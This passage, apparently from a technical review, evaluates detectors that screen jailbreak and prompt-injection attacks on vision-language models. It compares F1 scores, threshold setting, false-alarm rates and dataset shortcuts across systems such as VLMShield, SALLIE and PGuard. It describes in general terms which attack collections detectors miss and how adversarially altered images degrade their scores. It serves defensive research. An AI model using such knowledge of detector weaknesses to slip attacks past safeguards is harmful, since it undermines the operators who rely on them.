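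Lin and colleagues compared detectors on image-and-text prompts. These are the F1 scores, with the running-average version of PGuard:

| Benchmark | Llama Guard 4 (12B) | LlavaGuard (7B) | HiddenDetect (LLaVA-1.6-7B) | PGuard (Qwen3.5-9B) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SPA-VL | 0.535 | 0.256 | 0.658 | 0.797 |
| UnsafeBench | 0.326 | 0.582 | 0.234 | 0.516 |
| MM-SafetyBench | 0.608 | 0.269 | 0.779 | 0.682 |
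| VLGuard | 0.650 | 0.557 | 0.798 | 0.800 |
| HoliSafe | 0.337 | 0.424 | 0.649 | 0.711 |
| VLSBench | 0.129 | 0.641 | 0.215 | 0.763 |
| FigStep | 0.779 | 0.224 | 0.927 | 0.857 |
| BeaverTails-V | 0.426 | 0.535 | 0.845 | 0.798 |
| Mean | 0.474 | 0.436 | 0.638 | 0.741 |

PGuard had the highest mean, but HiddenDetect did better on MM-SafetyBench, FigStep and BeaverTails-V, and LlavaGuard did better on UnsafeBench. All of PGuard's lead over HiddenDetect comes from UnsafeBench and VLSBench. On the other six benchmarks, the two detectors averaged 0.774 and 0.776. LlavaGuard, which reads only images, also scored well above HiddenDetect on UnsafeBench and VLSBench, which suggests that the harm in those benchmarks is mostly in the images. The simplest version of PGuard averaged 0.635, no better than HiddenDetect, so the layer weighting alone does not explain the result.

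The comparison gives PGuard several advantages. Its developers ran the tests and set its thresholds on validation data, separately for each kind of risk and with separate values for prompts with images. They also had to choose HiddenDetect's threshold, because no official one exists, and they ran Llama Guard 4 with its released settings. Llama Guard 4 tends to flag too little, so a lower threshold might have raised its F1. PGuard read hidden states from a much newer model than HiddenDetect did, and its training data included SPA-VL's training set. Without SPA-VL, the means change little, to 0.732 for PGuard, 0.635 for HiddenDetect and 0.465 for Llama Guard 4.

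The choice of external guards for comparison leaves a bigger gap in the evidence. LlavaGuard ignores the prompt's text, and Llama Guard 4 did badly in other teams' tests too. GuardReasoner-Omni scored 0.926 on HoliSafe in Zhu and colleagues' tests, compared with PGuard's 0.711 here. The two set-ups were probably similar, because Llama Guard 4 scored about the same on HoliSafe in both papers (0.365 and 0.337). On text alone, PGuard's best mean F1 of 0.836 was level with the 0.834 of Qwen3Guard-Stream, an external guard with 8 billion parameters. These results show that an internal detector can match a good external guard on text, but not that internal detectors are more accurate on images.

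HiddenDetect's results on FigStep show how much detection scores depend on the test set-up. Lin and colleagues report an F1 of 0.927, its best result. *Rethinking Jailbreak Detection* reports an AUROC of 0.577, close to guessing, and in *SALLIE*'s tests HiddenDetect missed all 200 FigStep prompts. FigStep is a collection of attacks, so if Lin and colleagues added no benign prompts, their F1 means only that HiddenDetect caught about 86% of the attacks, at a threshold that may also flag many harmless images. *SALLIE* used a threshold that flagged at most 0.1% of benign validation prompts.

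### SALLIE and the question of closed models

*SALLIE*, first released in April 2026 and since revised, needs no trained classifier. It stores the hidden states of about 65,000 labelled prompts and finds the k most similar ones to each new prompt, separately at each layer. The score is:

p̄ = average over the chosen layers of (malicious neighbours / k)

If k is 5 and the numbers of malicious neighbours in three layers are 4, 5 and 3, the score is 0.8. With a threshold of 0.65, SALLIE blocks the prompt. One set of stored prompts covers both jailbreaks and prompt injections, whether the attacker types them or puts them in an image.

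The results depended heavily on which model supplied the hidden states. With Phi-3.5-vision, SALLIE caught all 646 attacks that used images and wrongly flagged 49 of 460 benign image prompts. It missed 313 of 913 typed attacks. With Gemma-3-4B, it flagged no benign image prompts but missed 189 of the image attacks, including all 140 from one set of injected instructions. With SmolVLM2, a smaller model, it missed 464 of the image attacks. The researchers can't say whether size, architecture or safety training made the difference.

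Some settings carried over between models. The researchers chose k, the compression and the range of layers on Gemma-3 and Phi-3.5, then kept them for Gemma-4-E2B. Adjusting only the threshold raised F1 on image prompts from 0.68 to 0.98. SALLIE did have to recompute its stored hidden states with the new model.

In all these tests, SALLIE read the hidden states of an open model running on the researchers' own machines. It could also guard a closed model if a separate open model supplied the hidden states, and nothing in the method rules this out. The bakery could run Phi-3.5-vision on its own computer, use SALLIE to classify each prompt from Phi's hidden states, and send only the accepted prompts to a rented model. SALLIE would then be an external detector, because it would need nothing from the rented model. It would be a kind of guard model whose verdict comes from the middle of the network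 instead of from its written answer.

*SALLIE* mentions using one model's hidden states to screen prompts for another, but does not evaluate it. Fang and colleagues describe the same idea for VLMGuard, which they call "pre-filter mode", with Qwen2.5-VL-7B reading prompts for a closed model such as GPT-5.4. The existing detection figures should largely carry over, because each test prompt had a fixed label and the score did not depend on how any model answered. They are less informative about images whose pixels an attacker has tuned against the closed model, since Phi or Qwen may process such an image normally. No published figure shows how many harmful answers from a closed model either detector would prevent.

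The arrangement also gives up the main saving, because the reading model has to process every prompt in full, on hardware the operator pays for, before the protected model processes it again. For SALLIE, the pass through the language model and the neighbour search together took 0.5 to 2.0 seconds for prompts with images, not counting the image encoder. Much of that time went into the search. For Gemma-3, compressing the hidden states to 64 numbers would cut the search from about one second to under 0.05 seconds with almost the same accuracy.

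In return, the operator can choose a separate model to read the prompts, based on how well its hidden states distinguish attacks from harmless prompts. The operator has no such choice when the detector must use the hidden states of the service's own model.

### What a builder gives up by staying external

The company that makes a closed model can read its hidden states, even though its customers cannot. *PGuard* cites systems from Anthropic and Google DeepMind that use internal classifiers on those companies' own models. A builder who rents such a model may therefore already have an internal detector screening prompts, with a policy and threshold that the builder does not control. That policy will not cover rules specific to the builder's application, such as keeping the bread recipe secret.

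A team that hosts an open model can use either an internal or an external detector. An internal detector adds very little work (PGuard increases the time to first token by at most 3.6%), but it has to be adapted when the model changes. PGuard needs a new choice of layers and new training for each model, even one from the same family. Representational Contrastive Scoring needs a new compression network, and SALLIE needs new reference states and at least a new threshold. VLMShield, an external detector, worked in front of both LLaVA and Qwen without any such adjustment. Retraining a small classifier takes little compute, but validating it takes labelled prompts and time, and a team that updates several models a year would repeat that work for each one.

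The accuracy case for internal detectors is weaker than their developers suggest. In the comparison that changed only the source of the numbers, hidden states scored higher by 1.7 points of AUROC with one distance measure and 7.7 with the other. Choosing a better scoring method or reading model often made a bigger difference. Large external models also remain competitive. GPT-4.1 mini, prompted to judge *SALLIE*'s test set, reached an F1 of 0.93, compared with 0.87 for SALLIE on Phi-3.5. It did better on typed prompts (0.98 against 0.79) and worse on images (0.85 against 0.96). The main drawback of an external detector is the extra computation, because matching a good internal detector on difficult prompts may take a second large model.

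An image that distorts the model's processing also changes an internal detector's input, as Zou and colleagues found with their text-trained classifiers, so the detector has to be trained on prompts with images. Even then, it can remain vulnerable to attackers who know how it works. When attackers with full access altered the images, VLMGuard's AUROC on Qwen2.5-VL-7B fell from 0.920 to 0.824, and HiddenDetect's fell from 0.760 to 0.489, slightly worse than guessing. If an external detector uses a different image encoder, the attacker has to fool two separate networks with the same image.

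## Setting the threshold and counting false alarms

A detector's score blocks nothing until an operator chooses a threshold, and each threshold turns the same score into a different detector. Qi and colleagues ran VLMShield at five thresholds on the benign questions of MM-Vet and on MM-SafetyBench, a collection of openly harmful requests with images:

| Threshold | Miss rate | Benign accuracy |
|---|---|---|
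| 0.3 | 10.04% | 100% |
| 0.4 | 5.27% | 99.34% |
| 0.5 | 0% | 96.33% |
| 0.6 | 0% | 90.46% |
| 0.7 | 0% | 83.84% |

VLMShield's threshold must apply to the probability that a prompt is benign, because fewer benign prompts pass as the threshold rises. At 0.7, a prompt passes only if VLMShield gives "benign" a probability of at least 70%. The paper is easy to misread on this point because its training formula uses the probability of "malicious". It also recommends thresholds of 0.6 or below for security-critical uses, although the lowest thresholds let the most attacks through. At 0.5, both readings give the same result because the two probabilities add up to one. But a builder who blocks prompts with a malicious probability of 0.6 or more gets the 5.27% miss rate in the table's 0.4 row, instead of the zero miss rate at 0.6.

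The miss rate of zero at a threshold of 0.5 is doubtful, because the paper's main results give 0.71% on MM-SafetyBench, apparently at the same default threshold and with the same benign accuracy. If the test used all 1,680 prompts that the researchers took from this collection, that is 12 misses. The researchers do not explain the difference, so the higher figure is safer for planning. The drop in benign accuracy from 99.34% to 96.33% amounts to six or seven of MM-Vet's 218 questions.

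### Why most blocks can be false alarms

Suppose a service receives a million prompts, 0.1% of them malicious, and its detector catches 98% of those. It blocks 980 malicious prompts and misses 20. The number of benign prompts it blocks depends on the false positive rate, for which the table uses VLMShield's results on two sets of benign questions:

| False positive rate | Malicious prompts blocked | Benign prompts blocked | Share of blocks that are right |
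|---|---|---|---|
| 3.67% | 980 | about 36,700 | 2.6% |
| 0.16% | 980 | about 1,600 | 38% |

At the higher rate, about 37 of every 38 blocked prompts are harmless. If π is the malicious share of the traffic, r the share of malicious prompts caught and f the false positive rate, then:

share of blocks that are right = πr / (πr + (1 − π)f)

In a test with equal numbers of malicious and benign prompts, 96% of the same detector's blocks would be correct, even with a false positive rate of 3.67%. In real traffic, catching more attacks hardly increases the share of blocks that are correct. A detector that caught all 1,000 attacks would raise it from 2.6% to 2.7%. For half of the blocks to be correct, the false positive rate has to fall to about 0.1%.

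False alarms also add up for each user. If the errors are independent, someone who sends 50 harmless prompts a week has an 85% chance of at least one false alarm that week when the false-alarm rate is 3.67%, and an 8% chance when it is 0.16%.

### Choosing the threshold from benign traffic

An operator should start by deciding what share of benign prompts the service can afford to block, say 1%. The next step is to run the detector on benign prompts from the service's own traffic that played no part in training, and to place the threshold so that it flags 1% of them. With 2,000 such prompts and a score that rises with suspicion, the threshold is the 21st-highest score, and the detector blocks anything above it. Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AUROC*, write the rule as:

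τ = Q₁₋α(scores of the benign prompts)

Here τ is the threshold, α is the tolerable false positive rate, and Q₁₋α is the value with a fraction 1 − α of the scores at or below it. If lower scores mean more suspicious prompts, as with VLMShield, the threshold comes from the low end of the list instead.

After fixing the threshold, the operator runs the detector on malicious prompts to measure the miss rate for each kind of attack. The operator also checks the false positive rate on a second set of benign prompts, because the threshold was chosen to meet the target rate on the first set.

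Real traffic contains some attacks, which can push the threshold too high if they are counted as benign. If 0.1% of the supposedly benign prompts are malicious and the target false-alarm rate is 1%, attacks make up at most a tenth of the prompts allowed above the threshold. If the target is 0.1%, they can make up all of them, and the threshold ends up so high that the detector misses nearly every attack. A person or a second detector should therefore check the highest-scoring prompts before anyone uses the sample to set a threshold.

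Low false-alarm targets also need large samples of benign prompts. *SALLIE* sets a limit of 0.1% in advance and, among the thresholds that meet it on validation data, takes the one with the lowest miss rate. The validation set had 1,000 benign image prompts, so the limit allowed a single false alarm. By the 95% bound that the paper uses, a detector that flags none of 460 benign prompts could still have a true false positive rate of up to 0.8%. By the same bound, an operator would need about 3,700 benign prompts without a false alarm to show that the rate is below 0.1%.

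*Detecting Unseen Jailbreak Sources* (2026) also sets its alarm limits beforehand. Its detector watches streams of prompts for attacks from an unfamiliar source. The paper sets one cap on alarms for streams from a single known source and another for streams that switch between known sources, then uses the smallest threshold that meets both. It uses no data from the unfamiliar source, so the test resembles the situation of an operator facing a new attack. *PGuard*, by contrast, does not state a target false positive rate for its thresholds.

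A detector with several scores needs a limit on their combined false alarms. *Why Jailbreaks Succeed in Diffusion Language Models* (2026) describes a detector that flags a prompt if any of three signals crosses its own threshold. When each threshold was set to flag 5% of benign prompts, the detector flagged about 14% of them. Dividing the target by the number of signals, so that each flags at most 1.67%, keeps the total at or below 5% on the prompts used to set the thresholds. The combined rate tends to rise with the number of scores. If each of PGuard's 29 risk categories wrongly flagged 1% of benign prompts independently, the detector would flag 25% of them.

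### Two meanings of "calibrated"

A detector's probabilities are calibrated if they match how often prompts are malicious. For example, about 80% of the prompts given a malicious probability of 80% should be malicious. *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates* (2026) distinguishes this from a calibrated operating point, which concerns only the error rates at the chosen threshold. The procedure above calibrates the operating point, so it works for any score that ranks prompts sensibly, even if a score of 0.8 does not mean an 80% chance that the prompt is malicious.

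Qi and colleagues mention that they calibrated VLMShield's probabilities, without naming a method. Even perfect calibration on their data would not carry over to a live service, because about half of their training prompts were malicious. A malicious probability of 90% means odds of 9 to 1 in such a mixture. If only 0.1% of prompts are malicious, and each kind otherwise looks the same as in training, the odds become:

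9 × (0.001 / 0.999) ≈ 0.009

The true probability is then about 0.9%. A prompt would need a score of 99.9% on the balanced data to have an even chance of being malicious in live traffic. The operator therefore has no particular reason to favor the default threshold of 0.5 and has to measure how it performs.

### When the traffic changes

A threshold keeps its false positive rate only while benign traffic resembles the prompts used to set it. Tehabsim and colleagues tested this with detectors for text prompts. They set thresholds for a 5% false positive rate using 200 prompts from Dolly, a curated collection of instructions, and then applied them to ToxicChat, a collection of prompts from real users. For MTK, a detector that reads hidden states, the false positive rate rose to between 11.6% and 27.2%, depending on the language model. A filter that only measures how unusual the wording is had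 a rate of 12.2% to 17.4%, so the problem also affects detectors that don't read hidden states.

With only 200 prompts, chance could raise the false-alarm rate to about 9%. But MTK's thresholds set on equally small samples of ToxicChat produced fewer false alarms than those set on Dolly, so the kind of prompt mattered as well as the number.

Resetting the thresholds on ToxicChat brought MTK's false positive rate back to between 3.2% and 5.4%, but MTK then caught fewer attacks. Averaged over twelve kinds of attack, the share caught fell from 96.5% to 57.0% on Llama-2 and from 93.3% to 74.2% on Llama-3. Much of the detector's apparent strength had come from blocking far more than 5% of real users' harmless prompts. Small changes in the false positive rate can also make a large difference. On Llama-2, MTK caught 11.4% of one kind of attack at a false positive rate of 5.4%, and all of it at 7.6%.

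*SALLIE* shows a similar failure with images. With Phi-3.5-vision, the detector flagged 49 of 460 benign image prompts (10.7%), although it had met its 0.1% limit on false alarms in validation data. The rate was 5% on the MM-Vet questions and 37% on the LLaVA-Bench questions. The detector's settings had the fewest misses on validation data, but their threshold was 0.06, so about six malicious examples among a prompt's 88 nearest neighbours, counted over eight layers, were enough to flag it. Other settings with a threshold of 0.68 also met the limit and were less fragile. In the test, they flagged no benign image prompts and caught 630 of 646 attacks.

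An operator can catch such changes by regularly checking a fresh sample of benign prompts. *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates* gives a usable alarm rule that counts a threshold as damaged if an update to the underlying model at least doubles or at least halves the false positive rate. A fall matters because it can mean that the scores have moved down and more attacks are getting through. For an external detector, the relevant update is a change to its own encoder, but a new group of users can also shift the scores.

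### Separate thresholds for text and images

Detector scores can differ considerably between text-only prompts and prompts with images, even when both are harmless. A single threshold may then keep the overall false positive rate within its limit while exceeding that limit for one group. For example, if 90% of harmless prompts are text-only with a false positive rate of 0.2%, and the rest have images and a rate of 8%, the overall rate is 0.98%, which is within a 1% limit.

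*PGuard*'s thresholds for text-only prompts and prompts with images can differ widely. One version on Qwen3.5-9B flags a text-only prompt for dangerous weapons at a probability of 74%, but a prompt with an image at 11%. Many of the image thresholds are exactly 10% and none is lower, so 10% was probably the lowest value the developers allowed. Changing only the thresholds in *SALLIE*'s method gave 0.61 for text and 0.90 for images on Gemma-3, but nearly equal values on Phi-3.5 (0.69 and 0.68). An operator cannot know in advance whether one threshold will work for both groups, and should measure false alarms for each before deciding.

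Even with separate thresholds for each group, flag rates can differ within a group. The same version of PGuard flagged 0.37% of text prompts from Alpaca, a collection of instructions, and 7.14% of those from WildChat, which come from real conversations. Some of the WildChat flags may be correct, since Tehabsim and colleagues note that an automatic process labelled those prompts benign.

### Why detectors at different false positive rates cannot be ranked

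Any detector can catch more attacks if its operator accepts more false alarms, so comparing catch rates means little unless the false positive rates are about the same. Comparing F1 scores does not solve this problem. In *SALLIE*'s tests on typed prompts with Phi-3.5, the nearest-neighbour version of Representational Contrastive Scoring had an F1 of 0.88 and SALLIE 0.79. But Representational Contrastive Scoring flagged an average of 32% of benign prompts over three training runs, while SALLIE flagged 0.5%. Among the 999,000 benign prompts in the earlier example, those rates would produce about 320,000 false alarms for Representational Contrastive Scoring and 5,000 for SALLIE. The F1 scores obscure this difference because the test had more malicious prompts than benign ones.

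SALLIE is not necessarily the better method, because the other detector might still catch more under a stricter limit on false alarms. To find out, a tester would have to set both detectors to the same false positive rate on the same benign prompts and compare their miss rates. Without this step, one detector can safely be ranked above the other only if it has both fewer misses and fewer false alarms.

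The order can also depend on the rate. On Llama-3, Tehabsim and colleagues compared MTK with a simple linear classifier on the same model's hidden states:

| Detector | AUROC | Caught at a 5% target | Caught at a 1% target |
|---|---|---|---|
| MTK | 0.962 | 74.2% | 17.4% |
| Linear classifier | 0.938 | 68.3% | 41.6% |

MTK has the higher AUROC and catches more attacks at a 5% false-alarm rate, but the linear classifier catches more than twice as many as MTK at 1%. For a service with few attacks and many users, the last column, or an even lower rate, matters most.

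### What each error costs and what a flag does

The tolerable false positive rate depends on what the two errors cost. With m for the miss rate, the expected cost per prompt is:

(1 − π) × f × (cost of a false alarm) + π × m × (cost of a miss)

Applied to a million prompts with 1,000 attacks, VLMShield's threshold table implies that raising the threshold from 0.3 to 0.4 stops about 48 more attacks and blocks about 6,600 more benign prompts. That is worthwhile if a miss is more than about 140 times as harmful as a false alarm. Raising it from 0.4 to 0.5 stops about 53 more attacks and blocks about 30,000 more benign prompts, so a miss would have to be about 570 times as harmful. Raising it to 0.6 blocks another 59,000 benign prompts and, by this table, stops no further attacks. These ratios are only approximate because the test set has so few benign questions.

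The bakery might well accept annoying 570 customers to prevent one leaked recipe. A missed attack does less harm on average if the protected model refuses most of the attacks that reach it, and more if the model can spend money or delete files.

The harm from a false alarm depends on how the system responds to a flag. Blocking the prompt denies the user an answer, while a warning or a request for more detail delays them by a few seconds. Qi and colleagues found that VLMShield wrongly flagged a question about a diagram for repairing a punctured tyre, and that adding a short phrase about the purpose corrected 94.5% of such errors. They do not report how often the same phrase would let a malicious prompt through, and an operator should test this before inviting users to rephrase.

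Human review is practical only when there are few flags. At one minute per flag, reviewing the flags in the million-prompt example would take about 630 hours at a false positive rate of 3.67%, and 43 hours at 0.16%. The user of a live chat will not wait for a reviewer, so the system still has to hold the prompt or let it through before anyone reviews it.

A second detector can do the review faster. *PGuard* describes a test in which a guard model checked the answers that PGuard had flagged. The share of ordinary answers blocked fell from 0.215% to 0.056%. On a test of jailbreak prompts and the answers to them, the share of flags that were right rose from 95.2% to 98.3%, but the share of harmful items caught stayed at 95.2%, because the guard model could not catch what PGuard had missed. The same limit applies when a second detector checks the prompts that a first has flagged, so the first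 should have a threshold that misses very little, even if it raises many false alarms. The operator should apply the tolerable false positive rate to the prompts that both detectors flag.

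## Testing on prompts unlike the training data

VLMShield flagged none of the roughly 4,400 benign test prompts that Qi and colleagues drew from the same collections as its training data, so its false positive rate on prompts of that kind is probably below 0.1%. It flagged 3.67% of the prompts in MM-Vet, a collection not used in training. An operator's traffic won't exactly match any of these collections, so results on unfamiliar prompts are a better guide to what users will experience.

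### VLMShield and seven other defences

Qi and colleagues compared VLMShield with seven other defences on two models, LLaVA-1.5-13B and Qwen2.5-VL-7B. In the in-distribution tests, which used held-out prompts from the training collections, VLMShield let through all the benign prompts and missed 0.19% of the image-based jailbreaks and none of the text-based ones.

The out-of-distribution tests used five other attack collections. VLMShield missed none of the attacks in FigStep, 0.41% in AdvBench-M (text jailbreaks with matching images), 0.71% in MM-SafetyBench, 1.62% in VLSafe (openly harmful requests) and 2.13% in HADES (altered images). The benign prompts came from MM-Vet and MMBench, a set of multiple-choice questions about images.

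This table gives the lowest and highest miss rates across all seven attack tests. Where a cell has two benign figures, LLaVA's comes first and Qwen's second.

| Defence | Miss rates, LLaVA | Miss rates, Qwen | Benign accuracy, MM-Vet | Benign accuracy, MMBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VLMShield | 0–2.13% | 0–2.13% | 96.33% | 99.84% |
| ASTRA | 3.88–14.86% | 1.72–7.83% | 93.54%, 95.80% | 97.66%, 94.64% |
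| VLMGuard (2024) | 9.26–22.95% | 5.72–13.96% | 95.00%, 96.08% | 96.92%, 98.00% |
| MirrorCheck | 15.36–30.15% | 15.36–30.15% | 89.41% | 90.17% |
| ECSO | 18.39–39.68% | 13.28–43.06% | 89.04%, 93.23% | 92.80%, 95.07% |
| JailGuard | 20.30–72.43% | 13.82–31.35% | 89.45%, 94.38% | 91.25%, 95.00% |
| CIDER | 37.20–61.30% | 37.20–61.30% | 93.28% | 97.46% |
| SelfReminder | 42.65–90.67% | 6.72–80.02% | Not reported | Not reported |

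ASTRA steers the protected model's hidden states away from harmful directions, and SelfReminder adds a safety reminder to the prompt, so neither is an external detector.

VLMShield had the lowest miss rate on every attack collection and the highest benign accuracy on every benign collection. Its ranking therefore doesn't depend on how the researchers set the other defences' thresholds. The size of its lead is less certain, because CIDER looks only for images with tuned pixels, which most of these attacks don't contain. VLMShield also trained on 80% of the JailbreakV-28K prompts in the study, an advantage that JailGuard and CIDER did not have.

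CIDER misses 37% of the image-based jailbreaks in JailbreakV-28K and 52% of HADES, more likely because HADES is harder for it than because it fails to generalise. CIDER was not trained on JailbreakV-28K, so training gave it no particular advantage on that collection. Qi and colleagues, however, interpret the higher miss rates outside JailbreakV-28K as a failure of the other defences to generalise.

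Some of the "out-of-distribution" attacks also resembled attacks in VLMShield's training data. According to Wang and colleagues, JailbreakV-28K includes attacks made with FigStep's method, and others that pair a harmful question with a related image, as MM-SafetyBench does. The miss rates of 0% and 0.71% on FigStep and MM-SafetyBench may therefore show only that VLMShield recognises new requests in a familiar format. HADES and VLSafe are better tests of unfamiliar attacks, and they produced its two highest miss rates, though both were still low.

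### How much 218 questions can show

Yu, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *MM-Vet*, collected 200 images and 218 questions to test whether VLMs can combine skills such as reading text, locating objects and doing arithmetic. Most of the images came from websites, ten came from an older set of questions about film scenes, and three are chest X-rays. The researchers did not try to represent any service's traffic.

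A false positive rate of 3.67% on 218 questions means eight false alarms. With so few, chance matters a lot, and a confidence interval shows how much. For a measured rate p on n prompts, the Wilson formula gives these 95% limits, with z = 1.96:

limits = (p + z²/(2n) ± z × √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/(4n²))) / (1 + z²/n)

The detector wrongly flagged 8 of the 218 prompts in MM-Vet, which gives a 95% confidence interval of 1.9% to 7.1% for the false-alarm rate. For a service that receives a million mostly benign prompts, that means roughly 19,000 to 71,000 false alarms, even if its users ask the same kinds of questions as MM-Vet.

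MM-Vet can't show whether VLMShield or VLMGuard raises fewer false alarms. With LLaVA, VLMGuard's false positive rate was 5.00%, or about eleven questions, compared with eight for VLMShield. Suppose VLMGuard flagged the same eight questions and three more. If the two detectors were equally good, all three extra false alarms would come from the same detector a quarter of the time. With Qwen, the difference is less than one question. MM-Vet does separate VLMShield from ECSO on LLaVA, where ECSO raised about 24 false alarms.

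VLMShield's false positive rate was much lower on MMBench, at 0.16%, or about one question in 625. Chance cannot plausibly explain the difference from MM-Vet, so the rate depends on which harmless questions people ask.

When a detector flags none of n prompts, the upper limit of the 95% confidence interval for its flag rate is about 3.7/n, or 1.2% for 300 prompts. Measuring a rate near 1% to within half a percentage point takes about 1,500 prompts. These calculations treat prompts as independent, which is often wrong for attack collections. A thousand jailbreaks made from a hundred harmful requests may provide little more information than a hundred independent prompts, because a detector tends to catch or miss versions of the same request together.

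### Learning the source instead of the intent

Suppose the bakery trains a detector on harmless questions from its website's help page and attacks from a security company's spreadsheet. Every question on the help page ends with a question mark, while the spreadsheet has no punctuation. The detector can label every training prompt correctly just by checking for a question mark. The same rule will work on every held-out prompt, because those come from the same two sources. But the detector will then block a customer who types "what time do you open" without a question mark.

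The question mark is a dataset shortcut, a feature that predicts a prompt's label by identifying its source, without showing intent. Shortcuts are hard to avoid when each source contains prompts of only one class, because any feature that identifies the source then also predicts the label. Such features can include text length, image resolution or a recurring phrase.

VLMShield's benign training prompts are captions and its malicious ones come from JailbreakV-28K, so a detector could get a perfect in-distribution score just by recognising the source of each prompt. VLMShield's 100% benign accuracy on held-out captions therefore doesn't show whether it relies on the source.

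The false alarms on MM-Vet are more informative. Qi and colleagues examined all of them and show two examples. One is the question about the repair diagram for a punctured tyre, on what to do after using a probe to widen the hole. The other is a question about a workflow diagram, "What is the second step suggested?" They explain that requests for steps are ambiguous because people ask for the steps of both business procedures and crimes.

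The training data suggest a simpler explanation. Some widely used image attacks include a request to list the steps of an activity shown in the picture, while prompts in a caption collection are unlikely to mention steps. VLMShield may have learned that a question about steps, together with an image of text or a diagram, usually comes from the attack collection. Eight false alarms are too few to confirm this, but a builder could easily test it with a few hundred harmless diagrams and questions about their steps.

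A phrase about the purpose corrected 94.5% of errors. That figure cannot be a share of these eight, because correcting seven would give 87.5% and correcting all eight would give 100%. It must come from a larger set that the paper does not describe.

### Leaving out one dataset at a time

One way to expose shortcuts is to remove a whole dataset from training and then test on it. *When Benchmarks Lie* (Fomin, 2026) did this with 18 datasets containing about 105,000 text prompts, 47% of them malicious. The prompts include jailbreaks, openly harmful requests, instructions hidden in emails and tool outputs, and ordinary questions and emails. The detectors were linear classifiers trained on a language model's hidden states.

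Fomin merged two closely related datasets, which left 17. For each dataset Dᵢ, the procedure is:

result i = performance on Dᵢ of a detector trained on every dataset except Dᵢ

The usual alternative, cross-validation, mixes all the datasets together, holds out a random fifth at a time and trains on the rest. The two methods gave very different results:

| Model supplying the hidden states | AUROC, cross-validation | AUROC, dataset left out | Gap in points |
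|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.996 | 0.912 | 8.4 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 0.999 | 0.920 | 8.0 |
| Qwen-3.5-4B | 0.998 | 0.845 | 15.4 |
| Qwen-3.5-2B | 0.998 | 0.829 | 16.5 |

With Llama, the detector scored the benign prompt above the malicious one in about 4 of every 1,000 malicious-benign pairs in cross-validation. When the dataset was left out of training, this rose to about 88 of every 1,000.

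Part of that fall could come from pooling scores from 17 separately trained classifiers to calculate the AUROC for left-out datasets, since a score of 0.7 from one may not mean the same as 0.7 from another. But accuracy at a fixed threshold, which doesn't require comparing scores across classifiers, also fell. On Enron, a collection of ordinary work emails, the Llama detector flagged 0.8% of held-out emails when it had trained on other Enron emails and 17.4% when it had not. On a set of attempts to extract a secret password, accuracy fell from 99.5% to 79.4%. For one of the six datasets with an official test set, though, the fall was only 1.2 points.

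Results for particular datasets were also hard to predict. The Llama detector caught 98.9% of the attacks in InjecAgent, a set of instructions hidden in tool outputs, without training on that dataset, while the detector on the smaller Qwen model caught none. Both had an AUROC above 0.99 in cross-validation, the standard test, so an operator could not have predicted the difference from those results.

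Llama's hidden states contain the information a detector would need to use shortcuts. A classifier could identify which dataset a prompt came from with 89.1% accuracy using the hidden states, and with 96.6% accuracy using a version that separates them into more interpretable features. But when Fomin removed 14 features that looked like shortcuts, AUROC changed by only 0.1 points, and Fomin does not claim that shortcuts cause the gap. Some of the fall may be due to attacks that were new to the detector, though this can't explain the results on the Enron emails, which contain no attacks.

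Removing the information about the source does not easily solve the problem. Fomin removed the 16 directions in the hidden states that best identified which dataset a prompt came from. Accuracy rose by 21.4 points on one left-out dataset but fell by 34.4 on another and by 1.75 overall, while removing random directions made almost no difference. The signals for source and intent evidently overlap. Seven standard remedies, including reweighting the data and balancing the classes, changed overall accuracy by between −1.75 and +0.7 points.

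Adding a few examples of the unfamiliar prompts to the training data may help more. *Rethinking Jailbreak Detection of Large Vision Language Models with Representational Contrastive Scoring* describes testing two versions of a detector on conversations that begin innocently and become harmful over several turns. Both failed when the training data contained no such conversations, but improved greatly after training on 5 to 10 of them.

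Fomin's detectors read hidden states and work only on text, so their results don't show how large the gap would be for VLMShield. But detectors that don't read hidden states can have the same problem. Fomin also tested two small external classifiers built to detect injected instructions in text. One flagged 4.2% of the benign prompts but caught 8% of the instructions hidden in outside content. The other caught 99.8% of the malicious prompts but also flagged 82.4% of the benign ones.

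The full procedure takes little compute for a small classifier, because the embeddings are computed only once and each retraining takes minutes. A guard model with billions of parameters has to be fine-tuned again for every repetition. The procedure also requires at least two sources for each class; VLMShield's training data, for example, would contain no malicious prompts if JailbreakV-28K were left out.

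### What VLMShield's clusters rule out

Qi and colleagues offer evidence against the objection about shortcuts. If VLMShield's embeddings mainly reflected features peculiar to each dataset, they reasoned, different datasets of the same kind of attack should lie in different places. They plotted the embeddings with t-SNE, which places similar embeddings near each other on a two-dimensional map. Three collections of image-based jailbreaks appeared close together and apart from the benign prompts. The same was true of two collections of text-based jailbreaks and of two collections of openly harmful requests.

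For comparison, the same maps were made from older image and word-count features and from the hidden states of Qwen2.5-VL-7B. The older features mixed benign and malicious prompts together. The hidden states separated them only partly, and the attack collections lay further apart.

VLMShield missed 2.13% of HADES, which is decent evidence against the narrowest kind of shortcut, which would be to recognise only the file format or stock phrases of JailbreakV-28K. A detector that did this would have missed far more of HADES and would not be expected to place it near JailbreakV-28K. VLMShield also passed more than 96% of both MM-Vet and MMBench, so it does not simply treat everything that isn't a caption as malicious.

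These results do not rule out a broader shortcut, in which the detector recognises the general look of an attack benchmark. Attack collections resemble each other in ways unrelated to intent. Many contain pictures of typed words or computer-generated scenes, and JailbreakV-28K itself includes FigStep's method. A detector that relied on this resemblance would produce the same maps and the same low miss rates. The benign prompts on the maps came from the caption collections, so they cannot show whether the detector uses this shortcut. Distances between groups on a t-SNE map are also unreliable, because the method preserves neighbourhoods better than distances.

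The researchers' own distance measurements fit poorly with the idea of a shared malicious meaning. They used maximum mean discrepancy, the statistic that is zero for identical distributions:

| | Benign | Image jailbreaks | Text jailbreaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image jailbreaks | 0.866 | | |
| Text jailbreaks | 0.906 | 1.000 | |
| Openly harmful requests | 0.746 | 0.870 | 0.879 |

Image and text jailbreaks lie further from each other than either does from the benign prompts. Openly harmful requests are closer to the benign prompts than to either kind of jailbreak. The network can separate all three kinds of malicious prompt from the benign ones, but it seems to do so by learning several regions instead of a single malicious region. A new kind of attack might fall outside all of these regions.

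Qi and colleagues don't report results for harmless prompts that look like an attack benchmark, or for harmful prompts that look like ordinary use. Testing both would settle whether VLMShield recognises intent. If it does, it should pass the harmless prompts and catch the harmful ones.

### Harmless prompts that look dangerous

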